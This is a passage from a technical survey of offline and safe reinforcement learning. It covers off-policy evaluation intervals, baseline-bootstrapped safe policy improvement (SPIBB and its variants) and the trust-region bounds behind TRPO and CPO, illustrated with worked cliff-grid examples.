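The argument works because every sequence of actions leads to a different state. When many routes lead to the same state, a method can combine information from different episodes, but importance sampling doesn't do this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a case where a log from a random policy intuitively has enough information to evaluate any policy, yet the variance of importance sampling is exponential in the horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites work by Kallus and Uehara on the efficiency bound, which is the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular parametric model. With Markov structure, this bound is generally polynomial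 in the horizon instead of exponential.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the large-sample variance of the plug-in estimator, which counts transitions, builds a model from them and computes the policy's value in it:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_b\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{e}(s,a)}{d_h^{b}(s,a)}\right)^2\mathrm{Var}\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')\,|\,s,a\big)\right].$$

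Here $d_h^e$ and $d_h^b$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the behaviour policy reach a state-action pair at step h, and $V_{h+1}$ is the new policy's value from the next step. Each term depends on how often the log reaches a pair by any route, and a step whose outcome is certain adds nothing. With our coin-flipping behaviour policy, only the three slippery moves contribute, with ratios of 8, 16 and 32. The variance per episode is 0.082, while importance sampling has a variance of 76, or 4.7 if its weights stop at the goal.

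This calculation also shows why a large-sample formula should be used with care. With a variance of 0.082, a normal approximation gives a margin of 0.1 after about 22 episodes. But a log of that size has a roughly 70% chance of containing no episode that follows the edge route all the way to the goal, in which case the model would have no data on part of the route.

### Intervals from 2025 and 2026

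Wang and colleagues generate new episodes from the estimated model under the behaviour policy, apply the plug-in estimator to them, and repeat this to measure how much the estimate varies. Because the model needs only transitions, they can also use fragments of episodes. They prove that the interval's coverage, the probability that it contains the true value, approaches the intended level as the log grows, even when the behaviour policy is unknown and is estimated from the log.

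They tested the method on a cliff-walking grid where a fall costs 50, every other move costs 1, and 40% of moves are random. These are the results for intervals with an intended coverage of 95%, compared with a bootstrap that resamples whole episodes:

| Logged episodes | Model-based coverage | Model-based width | Whole-episode coverage | Whole-episode width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
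| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

At 50 episodes the model-based intervals are useless, since they are very wide and still miss the true value more than a quarter of the time. With 500 or more episodes, both methods are close to their intended coverage. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The model-based method did better in a second test problem with two states and ten steps, where its intervals at 100 episodes had 93% coverage and were about a tenth narrower than those from whole episodes.

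In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) add synthetic episodes from a generative model to the logged data. Their method for estimating a policy's average value, DR-PPI, fits the generative model to half the log and uses it to simulate the new policy. It then corrects the simulated estimate with the other half by comparing reweighted real returns with simulated returns from the same starting states. The method repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. They report correct coverage in simulations of inventory control, sepsis treatment and robotics, and on a set of hospital records. The proof is again for large samples, and it doesn't account for the bias introduced when they cap extreme weights, as they sometimes do in practice.

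Their other method, CP-Gen, concerns a single starting state and has a guarantee for finite samples, with some loss of coverage. To estimate its weights, it pools episodes with similar starting states and similar differences between real and simulated returns. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one term in the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\;\epsilon_s^{3d/2}\,\epsilon_r^{3/2}},$$

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and the two radii $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_r$ define "similar". With one dimension and both radii at 0.1, this term falls to 0.1 only after 100 million episodes. The theorem also covers the difference between one real return and one simulated return, and a band that contains most such differences can miss their average. If a simulator omits a 2% chance of falling, for instance, 98% of the differences may be zero. The central 95% band is then zero too, although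 the simulator overestimates the policy's value.

Betting methods give bounds that hold at any sample size. To test a possible value of the mean, the analyst imagines a gambler who bets on each new observation in a game that is fair if that value is correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the analyst can reject any value for which this happens. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) applies this method to importance-weighted rewards, and gets an upper bound by applying it to w(1−r), whose mean is one minus the policy's value. The results are for contextual bandits, where each episode is a single decision and the weight is a single ratio.

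## Improving on a baseline where data are plentiful

An importance-sampling test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. If the policy is clearly better than the baseline in twenty cells of the grid and doubtful in five, the test may reject it, and the designer keeps the baseline everywhere. Model-based methods can treat each state separately. They estimate the next-state probabilities of every state-action pair from the log, bound the error of each estimate, and change the baseline only where the bound is small.

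The bound is the L1 inequality from the analysis of R-MAX. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, apply it to all pairs simultaneously. With probability at least 1−δ, the estimate for every pair is within

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

of the truth, where n(s,a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log. On the grid, an error of 0.02 requires about 125,000 samples of every pair if δ covers only the transitions. Estimating the rewards as well doubles the number of statements that must hold, which raises the requirement to about 128,000.

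### One model for both policies

Petrik and colleagues consider every transition model M within these error limits. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline,

$$\max_\pi\;\min_M\;\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\big],$$

where $J_M$ is the expected return in model M. The baseline's own gain is 0, so the maximum is never negative. If the real environment is among the models, the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline.

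Both returns in this formula come from the same model. Suppose the baseline follows the edge route, but at the start it moves left into the wall half the time. The new policy always goes up from the start and is otherwise identical. If the slip probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the new policy's value lies between 3.87 and 5.31 and the baseline's between 3.52 and 4.83. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case will reject the new policy. But both policies cross the same three slippery cells, and the new one is better by at least 0.35 at every slip probability in that range.

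The best solution may have to choose between actions at random. One of the paper's examples has two possible models. One action gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the solution's shortfall from the optimum is at most

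$$\min\left\{\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\bar e_{*}+\bar e_{b}),\;\; J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_b)\right\}$$

for rewards of at most 1. Here $\bar e_*$ and $\bar e_b$ are the model errors averaged over the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit, so errors elsewhere don't matter. With an error of 0.02 everywhere, the first term is 7.2 on the grid. The cautious baseline is only 0.70 below the optimum, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing beyond not doing worse than the baseline.

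Finding this policy is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst model for a given policy. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's own transitions as exactly known. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and an efficient algorithm can find the policy with the best worst-case return. The approximation did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce, based on averages over 40 runs of a test problem modeled on a website's customers. The policy that was optimal in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline.

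If the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the approximation treats all transitions as exactly known and reduces to ordinary planning in the estimated model. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) raise this objection in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* and offer a simpler method, SPIBB.

### Copying the baseline where counts are low

SPIBB takes the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold m. It then works as follows:

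1. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than m samples as rare.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log.
3. Compute the value of each action in this estimated model under the current policy, starting with the baseline.
4. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value.
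5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions, two of them rare. They also describe a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it:

| Action | Estimated value | Samples | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
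| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate rests on too few samples, so neither method raises the action's probability. The policy's average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0 with SPIBB and to 3.2 with the variant, but only SPIBB has a safety theorem.

The proof works because every permitted policy, including the baseline, takes rare actions with the same probabilities. Laroche and colleagues combine actions into compound moves, each of which starts with a well-sampled action and then follows the baseline's rare actions until the agent next has a free choice. If the baseline collected the log, the log contains enough samples of each compound move, even if it says little about the individual rare actions. A version of the simulation lemma then bounds the error in a policy's value. Applying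 it to both the new policy and the baseline shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy is at most ε worse than the baseline, where

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{(gain predicted by the estimated model)}.$$

### Eight million samples or twenty

With ε = 1 and no predicted gain, the theorem requires a threshold on the grid of 8.2 million samples for each action whose probability SPIBB may change. If the model predicts a gain of 0.70, 2.8 million samples are enough to limit the loss to 1, but ruling out any loss takes 16.7 million. If the baseline tries an action once every 100 episodes, collecting 8.2 million samples of it takes 820 million episodes.

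With a threshold of 128,000, which limits the transition error to 0.02, the guarantee would still allow a loss of 8, almost twice the cautious policy's entire value. Part of that figure comes from looseness in the proof. By the ordinary simulation lemma, an error of 0.02 can distort the difference between two policies' values by at most 1.8. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that one factor of 2 in their lemma is unnecessary. Removing it would cut the threshold to a quarter of its size.

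The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 100. One test problem is a 5-by-5 gridworld with four actions, a discount of 0.95 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound on the loss in that gridworld is 128, although no return exceeds 1. In practice, then, the threshold is tuned, and the evidence that a threshold of 20 is safe comes from the experiments.

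A calculation on the cliff grid shows why such a small threshold can work. Suppose the log contains exactly 20 tries of each of the three slippery moves, the slip probability is unknown but equal in all three cells, and everything else is known. The planner takes the edge if the edge's estimated value is higher than the cautious policy's. If the true slip probability is 0.1, the edge is worse by 0.43, but the planner still chooses it about 20% of the time. The edge is worse by more than 1 only if the slip probability is above 0.146. In that case the log usually contains enough falls to bring the edge's estimated value below the cautious policy's, and the planner chooses the edge less than 4% of the time.

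For this one decision, 20 samples are enough at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The theorem requires 8.2 million because it covers every transition pattern among 25 states and assumes the errors in all state-action pairs shift the values in the worst direction.

### The worst one per cent of runs

Average performance over many logs can be high even if a few of them produce a terrible policy. Laroche and colleagues therefore repeated their gridworld experiment 100,000 times and also reported the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average performance in the worst 1% of runs. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the optimum was 0.6.

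Ordinary planning in the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs sometimes did far worse than the baseline, even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log contained only one or two examples of them. If those examples happened to turn out well, the planner's policy relied on those actions. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs, except with low thresholds on logs of only ten episodes. The SPIBB variant without a theorem was even safer and usually performed better.

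Other methods in the comparison are pessimistic, meaning they assume that poorly sampled actions are bad. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, divide the field into methods that lower the values of uncertain actions and methods that restrict the permitted policies, as SPIBB does. The simplest way to lower values, which they call R-MIN, reverses R-MAX by giving every rarely sampled state-action pair the worst possible value.

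Pessimism can make an agent avoid the goal. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, a planner that maximised its worst-case return stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had plenty of data but earned nothing. A milder method subtracts a penalty of c/√n from the reward of a state-action pair with n samples. Theory suggests a c of about 100 for this gridworld, but in the experiments an agent with a c of 0.004 or more was too cautious to approach the goal. With 0.002 or less, it behaved much like an ordinary planner. A c of 0.003 gave very good average results but some very bad runs with small datasets.

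The importance-sampling method was nearly safe, but its best setting was δ = 0.9, so its nominal confidence was only 10%.

How well each method works also depends on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated MDPs with a baseline only slightly better than random, ordinary planning was among the best methods for both average performance and safety, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

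The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used logs from a random policy instead, SPIBB was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 episodes or fewer. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to baselines that must be estimated from the log.

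### A better action that nobody tried

Suppose the cautious policy collected the log on our grid. In the cell above the start, it always went up, so the log contains no moves to the right from there. SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of 0 for that move, so the new policy never goes right there, however many episodes the log contains, and the designer never gains the extra 0.70 from the edge route. On the grid with the hidden bridge, the designer would lose 4.70 by never moving right from the start.

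Collecting a new log with the improved policy doesn't help, because that policy also never takes the missing action. Somebody has to try the action deliberately. If there is no bridge, trying the move to the right from the start 20 times will cause 20 falls.

The guarantee compares the new policy only with the baseline, so none of this violates it. When the baseline is poor and deterministic, the new policy can have a valid certificate and still improve on it very little.

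### Tighter bounds and a faulty proof

Most of the logarithm in SPIBB's threshold comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for a move that could lead to any of the S states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this factor by splitting each random move into a chain of two-way choices. A move with three possible outcomes becomes a choice between the first state and the other two, then a choice between those two. The split adds imaginary states but changes no probabilities or values. It happens only in the proof, so SPIBB itself stays the same.

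The threshold then grows with the logarithm of S instead of with S. On the cliff grid, it falls from 8.2 million to 4.6 million. A more exact bound for two-way choices, based on the beta distribution, lowers it to about 3.3 million. Wienhöft and colleagues' 100-state example still needs over 10 million samples per pair, which they call infeasible.

They therefore tested the improvement indirectly. They chose a small threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss the theorem allows at that threshold, and used their tighter bounds to find lower thresholds that allowed the same loss. On a 25-state gridworld, SPIBB with the beta-based threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. Over 1,000 repetitions on each of three test problems, ordinary planning again fell well below the baseline in its worst runs for several amounts of logged data.

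Prior knowledge can reduce the data requirement further. On our grid, 12 state-action pairs share one slip probability, so a designer who knows this can pool the samples from all 12. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) develops methods that use such known relationships.

Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with a budget. It allows the policy to change any action's probability, but the changes in each state, weighted by the errors of the estimates, must satisfy

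$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)|\le b.$$

Its authors claimed that the method was provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues found that the proof wrongly assumes the expected error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. Their counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of n final states with equal probability. The samples are divided among the final states, and because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample count, the average error there is at least √n times larger. With γ = 0.9, the assumption fails even for n = 2.

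Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by adding a condition on the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model, and they proved that this version is safe. A heuristic version without a proof performed best in their experiments. They also concluded that the bounds of the provably safe methods become useful only with huge amounts of data.

### Several rewards at once

A new policy can earn a higher return than the baseline and still make a robot fall more often. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) give each concern its own reward signal and require the new policy to be no more than ε worse than the baseline on every signal, with probability at least 1−δ. This follows the Seldonian framework, in which the user defines undesirable behaviour and the algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy that shows it. The user also chooses how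 to weight the rewards, and these weights determine what the policy maximises within the limits.

Their algorithm adds one condition per reward to Soft-SPIBB. In every state, the new policy's average advantage over the baseline in the estimated model must be at least 0 for each reward. They prove that the loss on any reward is then at most $b\,V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Extra rewards require little additional data because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards.

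On the grid, adding a second reward of −1 for each fall would preserve the cautious baseline's record only if the tolerance is set to match the scale of that reward. With ε = 1, even a policy that always falls would meet the condition. If the penalty is raised to 100, a tolerance of 1 allows the probability of falling to rise by roughly one percentage point. But this also raises V_max from 10 to 100, and because SPIBB's threshold grows with the square of V_max, the threshold rises from 8.2 million to 820 million. The condition also only compares the new policy with the baseline, so if the baseline already goes along the edge, the new policy may keep falling in 5.9% of attempts.

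Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with pits, using logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes and δ = 0.1. Planning with a weighted sum of the rewards often left at least one reward lower than under the baseline, however large the log was. Their method and a version based on importance sampling both kept this failure rate below 10%. After tuning, their method improved more on the baseline than the importance-sampling version did. They tried budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, even the smallest budget allows a loss of 1,000 in theory, so the low failure rates are an experimental result.

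They also applied it to hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, grouped into 750 states with 25 possible treatments. One reward measured survival and the other penalised treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the data. Maximising survival alone raised the estimated survival score from the clinicians' 65 to 98, but also raised the score for rare treatments from 14 to 28. With the same weights, their method raised the survival score only to 66 and left the score for rare treatments almost unchanged. With equal weight on both rewards, it raised the survival score to 87 and lowered the score for rare treatments to 2.5.

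These scores are off-policy estimates, and the authors warn that the policies are not ready for hospital use. The dataset is also far too small for the theoretical guarantees. With 750 states, a state-action pair needs about 270 samples before the standard L1 bound drops below 2, the largest possible L1 distance.

*SNPL* (2025) takes another approach to multiple objectives. It narrows a set of candidate policies using lower bounds with random noise added, so the selection depends only slightly on any one record. This lets it choose and check a policy on the same data, with a correction to the bounds. If no candidate passes, it returns the baseline.

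### What neural networks keep of the guarantee

When states are camera images, every state-action pair is rare, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version by Laroche and colleagues, replaces counts with pseudo-counts, which also include samples of the same action in nearby states at reduced weight.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" tests SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. DQN, the standard algorithm it builds on, produced policies much worse than the baseline. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline on average with thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. The paper's theorems cover only finite MDPs with real counts, so the evidence of safety here is again experimental.

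Pseudo-counts can also remove the protection that SPIBB gives against untried actions. Suppose neighbouring cells on the grid are 0.2 apart and a sample counts for 1 minus its distance. If the log contains 100 moves to the right from a safe cell, the slippery cell below it gets a pseudo-count of 80 for the same move, even if nobody has tried it there. With a threshold of 20, the planner may choose that move freely, based on a network's estimate of its value.

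Wienhöft and colleagues note that other offline methods for high-dimensional problems often do not address reliable improvement over a baseline, and that extending the guarantee to such problems is still difficult. The data requirement is also an obstacle for finite MDPs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines safe policy improvement with a shield, says that each state-action pair needs a substantial amount of data and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

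## KL trust regions and the size of each update

SPIBB changes a policy only where data are plentiful, whereas trust-region methods allow changes in every state but keep each update small. The agent runs its current policy, uses the new data to choose a slightly different one, and repeats this hundreds of times. A guarantee for such a method needs a limit on how much a small change in the action probabilities can reduce the return.

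### The performance difference lemma

Let π be the current policy, π′ a possible replacement and J the expected discounted return. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula that they take from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

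The advantages are those of the old policy, but the states and actions come from running the new one. The formula follows from writing each advantage as the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$ and adding up the discounted terms. Every value except $V_\pi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's discounted reward minus $V_\pi(s_0)$, which is the difference in return.

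On the grid, let π be the cautious policy and π′ the edge policy, and suppose that the cautious policy goes straight up from any slippery cell. Both policies start by going up, which has advantage 0. The edge policy then moves right three times, with advantages of about −0.10, −0.10 and −0.12. These are negative because an agent that made one of these moves and then returned to the cautious policy would add a 2% risk of falling without saving any moves. The last move along the edge has advantage 1.51 because it brings the agent directly above the goal. After discounting and allowing for falls, the three losses total 0.25 and the gain is 0.95. The difference of 0.70 is the gap between 5.00 and 4.30.

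### A prediction from old data

A designer can't use this formula directly to choose an update, because it depends on which states the new policy will visit. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the old policy. Schulman and colleagues keep these old visits and change only the actions, which gives a predicted gain of

$$G(\pi')=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

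The surrogate is the old return plus this predicted gain. It has the same slope as the true return at the current policy, so it is accurate for very small policy changes. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that this is because similar policies lead to similar state distributions.

The prediction can be badly wrong for larger changes. The cautious policy never visits the slippery cells, so the predicted gain from switching to the edge policy includes only the first move to the right. This gives −0.09, although the true gain is 0.70. Exact policy iteration, which improves the action in every state, visited or not, would find the edge route in four rounds.

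The surrogate's prediction can also be too high. Suppose the current policy is cautious but moves left into the wall half the time at the start, and the new policy always goes up. Under the current policy, the agent keeps bumping into the wall and makes an average of 1.82 discounted visits to the start, compared with one under the new policy. The surrogate uses the 1.82 figure, so it predicts a gain of 0.71 when the true gain is 0.39.

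### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy π′ with a high predicted gain and then moves only part of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a|s).$$

The predicted gain of this mixture is αG(π′). Its error is proportional to α² because the agent has to depart from the old policy twice before the surrogate goes wrong, once to change which states it reaches and once to act differently when it gets there. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the guarantee is

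$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\alpha\,G(\pi')-\frac{2\gamma \bar A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where Ā is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of π′.

For the agent that bumps into the wall, G is 0.71 and Ā is 0.39, so the penalty is 70α². The guaranteed gain is largest, at 0.0018, when α = 0.005, which raises the probability of going up from 50% to 50.25%. Switching completely would gain 0.39, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gain.

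The algorithm must also estimate the advantages. Returns on the grid lie between 0 and 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality, distinguishing an advantage of 0.39 from zero with 95% confidence takes about 980 simulated episodes for one action in one state. On the gridworld of Thomas and colleagues, 1,400 episodes were not enough for the algorithm to change the policy once. They note that the algorithm's analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, and that Kakade's thesis gives part of the number of episodes only up to an unspecified constant.

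According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither conservative policy iteration nor its extension, safe policy iteration, has a version with function approximation that still guarantees improvement at each step.

### The TRPO theorem

Neural networks can't easily represent a mixture of policies, so Schulman and colleagues prove a bound for any two policies. Suppose the total variation between their action probabilities is at most v in every state. The proof compares two agents, one following each policy, that share the same random numbers:

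1. The random numbers can be arranged so that, in any given state, the agents choose the same action with probability at least 1−v.
2. The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of 0, so only disagreements contribute to the new policy's average advantage. In any state it is therefore at most $2vA_{\max}$ in size, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.
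3. After t steps, the agents have disagreed at least once with probability at most tv. Only then can they be in different states, where the average advantages differ by at most $4vA_{\max}$.
4. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most $4tv^2A_{\max}$. Adding up these errors with discounting gives $4\gamma A_{\max}v^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Schulman and colleagues then replace v² with the KL divergence, which is never smaller:

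$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big).$$

An algorithm that always picks the policy with the largest right-hand side can never reduce the return, because keeping the current policy makes that side 0.

With γ = 0.9 and A_max = 1, the coefficient is 360. A predicted gain of 0.1 guarantees an improvement only if the KL divergence stays below 0.0003 in every state. Changing an action's probability from 50% to 51.2% produces about that much divergence. Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the one Schulman and colleagues use and would halve the coefficient to 180.

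An A_max of 1 is too low for the grid. Under the cautious policy, stepping down from the last slippery cell has an advantage of −6.43, which raises the coefficient to about 2,300. For the agent that bumps into the wall, the best guaranteed update would then change the probability of choosing "up" from 50% to 50.015%. The theorem uses the largest absolute advantage anywhere in the environment, so the fatal step down limits this update even though it is unrelated to the choice at the start.

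### From the theorem to the algorithm

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues actually ran, departs from the theorem in four ways:

1. A fixed limit κ on the KL divergence replaces the penalty, because the theoretical penalty would make the steps far too small. Every experiment used κ = 0.01. If an update has that divergence in some state and A_max is 1, the theorem rules out a loss only when the predicted gain is at least 3.6. TRPO accepts any predicted gain above zero.
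2. The limit applies to the average KL divergence over the states the old policy visits, not to the maximum over all states. A separate limit for every state would be impractical to enforce.
3. Estimates from sampled episodes replace the exact advantages. The theorem ignores estimation error, although Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over.
4. TRPO doesn't solve the optimisation problem exactly. It treats the predicted gain as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, and computes a step from these approximations. It then shrinks the step until the predicted gain is positive and the average divergence is within κ, measuring both on the sampled data. Without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

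Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO still tends to improve steadily. It trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk over 200 updates, each using between 50,000 and 1 million simulated steps. With the experiments' discount of 0.99 and an A_max of 1, the theorem's coefficient is 39,600, which is too large for the theorem to account for the steady progress. The learning curves are averages over five runs, which could hide a bad update in a single run.

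"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compared limiting the average KL divergence across states with limiting the maximum, but only on cart-pole balancing with a six-parameter policy. Limiting the maximum made learning slightly slower but otherwise had a similar effect. A policy with so few parameters can't easily change its behaviour in one rare state without changing it elsewhere, so this test is weak evidence about large networks.

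### What an average hides

Suppose that in the cell above the start, the current policy goes up 99% of the time and right, into the first slippery cell, 1% of the time. In the slippery cell, it goes back up 99% of the time and steps down into the cliff 1% of the time. The agent falls in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts.

An update reverses the two probabilities in the slippery cell, so that the agent steps off the cliff 99% of the time. It also raises the probability of entering that cell from 1% to 9%. The KL divergence in the slippery cell is 4.5, which is 450 times TRPO's limit of κ = 0.01 on the average divergence. But the cell accounts for only 0.08% of the old policy's discounted visits, so it adds only 0.0036 to the average. The change in the cell above the start adds another 0.0055. The average is therefore 0.009, and the update satisfies the constraint even though the new agent falls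 in 8.9% of its attempts.

With exact advantages, the surrogate would predict a loss of 0.05 from this update, but the real loss is 0.38. TRPO would therefore make the change only if a gain elsewhere outweighed the predicted loss, or if its estimates were wrong. Wrong estimates are quite likely in such a rare state, because a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no visit to the slippery cell. The cell then adds nothing to the measured divergence, and the batch contains no data on how the updated network acts there.

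A limit of 0.01 on the maximum divergence would have kept the probability of stepping off the cliff in that cell below about 3%. But enforcing this limit requires knowing every state the agent might reach. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) argues that bounds based on the maximum therefore can't be evaluated when the environment's states are unknown.

### A bound for the average

Achiam proves a different bound that needs only the average. A new policy can reach unfamiliar states only by first acting differently in a familiar one, so the average change over familiar states limits how far the visits can shift. If $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the average total variation over the old policy's discounted visits, the result is

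$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi')-\frac{2\gamma\bar A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\overline{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

The total variation v appears here to the first power, rather than squared as in the TRPO theorem. In that theorem, one factor of v comes from how rarely the two policies reach different states, and the other from how similarly they act once there. A limit on the average variation provides only the first factor, because the new policy may do anything in a state the old one almost never visited.

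Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this bound to calculate the worst loss from one trust-region update. The old policy itself satisfies the limit and has a predicted gain of 0, so an exactly solved update predicts a gain of at least 0. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is at most √(κ/2). The return can therefore fall by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\bar A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

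For κ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and Ā = 1, this is 12.7. The returns of any two policies on the grid differ by at most 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing at TRPO's usual setting. Keeping the worst loss below ε = 1 would require κ to be about 0.00006. If the limit of 0.01 applied to the maximum divergence instead, Pinsker's inequality and the TRPO theorem would bound the loss by 1.8, and a slightly sharper version of the theorem's last step would bound it by 1.1.

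Achiam also works out the effect of inaccurate advantages. If the estimates in a state can be wrong by up to c, the penalty factor there rises from γĀ/(1−γ) to c + γĀ/(1−γ). On the grid with Ā = 1, the factor is 9, so c = 1 increases it by only 11%. But the designer has to know c, which is the largest error over all actions, including those the agent has hardly tried. The correction also assumes exact averages over the visited states, so it leaves out the error from using a finite batch.

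The designer must also supply Ā. Achiam observes that a worst-case value may make the steps too small and that a guess may let the policy get worse. His paper is purely theoretical.

### Constraints on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) adds a limit on expected cost to the trust region. Let $J_C$ be a policy's expected discounted cost, let $A_C$ be the corresponding advantage and let $\ell$ be the largest cost the designer will accept. Each update maximises the predicted gain in reward, subject to an average KL divergence of at most κ and

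$$J_C(\pi)+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A_C(s,a)\;\le\;\ell.$$

The left-hand side predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's visits, so CPO can estimate it without running the new policy. Achiam and colleagues apply their bound to costs and prove that the true cost exceeds $\ell$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\bar A_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar A_C$ is the cost version of Ā. Suppose a fall on the grid costs 1 and $\ell$ is 0.05. With $\bar A_C=1$ and κ = 0.01, the permitted excess is again 12.7, although no episode can cost more than 1. Limiting the excess to 0.01 would require a κ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

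Discounting weakens the constraint further. The edge policy falls in 5.9% of attempts, but its falls happen on the third, fourth and fifth moves, so its expected discounted cost is 0.043. It therefore satisfies a cost limit of 0.05 while exceeding a 5% limit on the probability of falling.

CPO solves each update approximately, as TRPO does, and estimation errors can produce a policy that breaks the limit. If no policy within the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and moves as far as κ allows in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest. The bound doesn't cover these steps because it assumes that the update satisfies the constraint on predicted cost. The agent keeps running policies that break the limit until the cost comes down.

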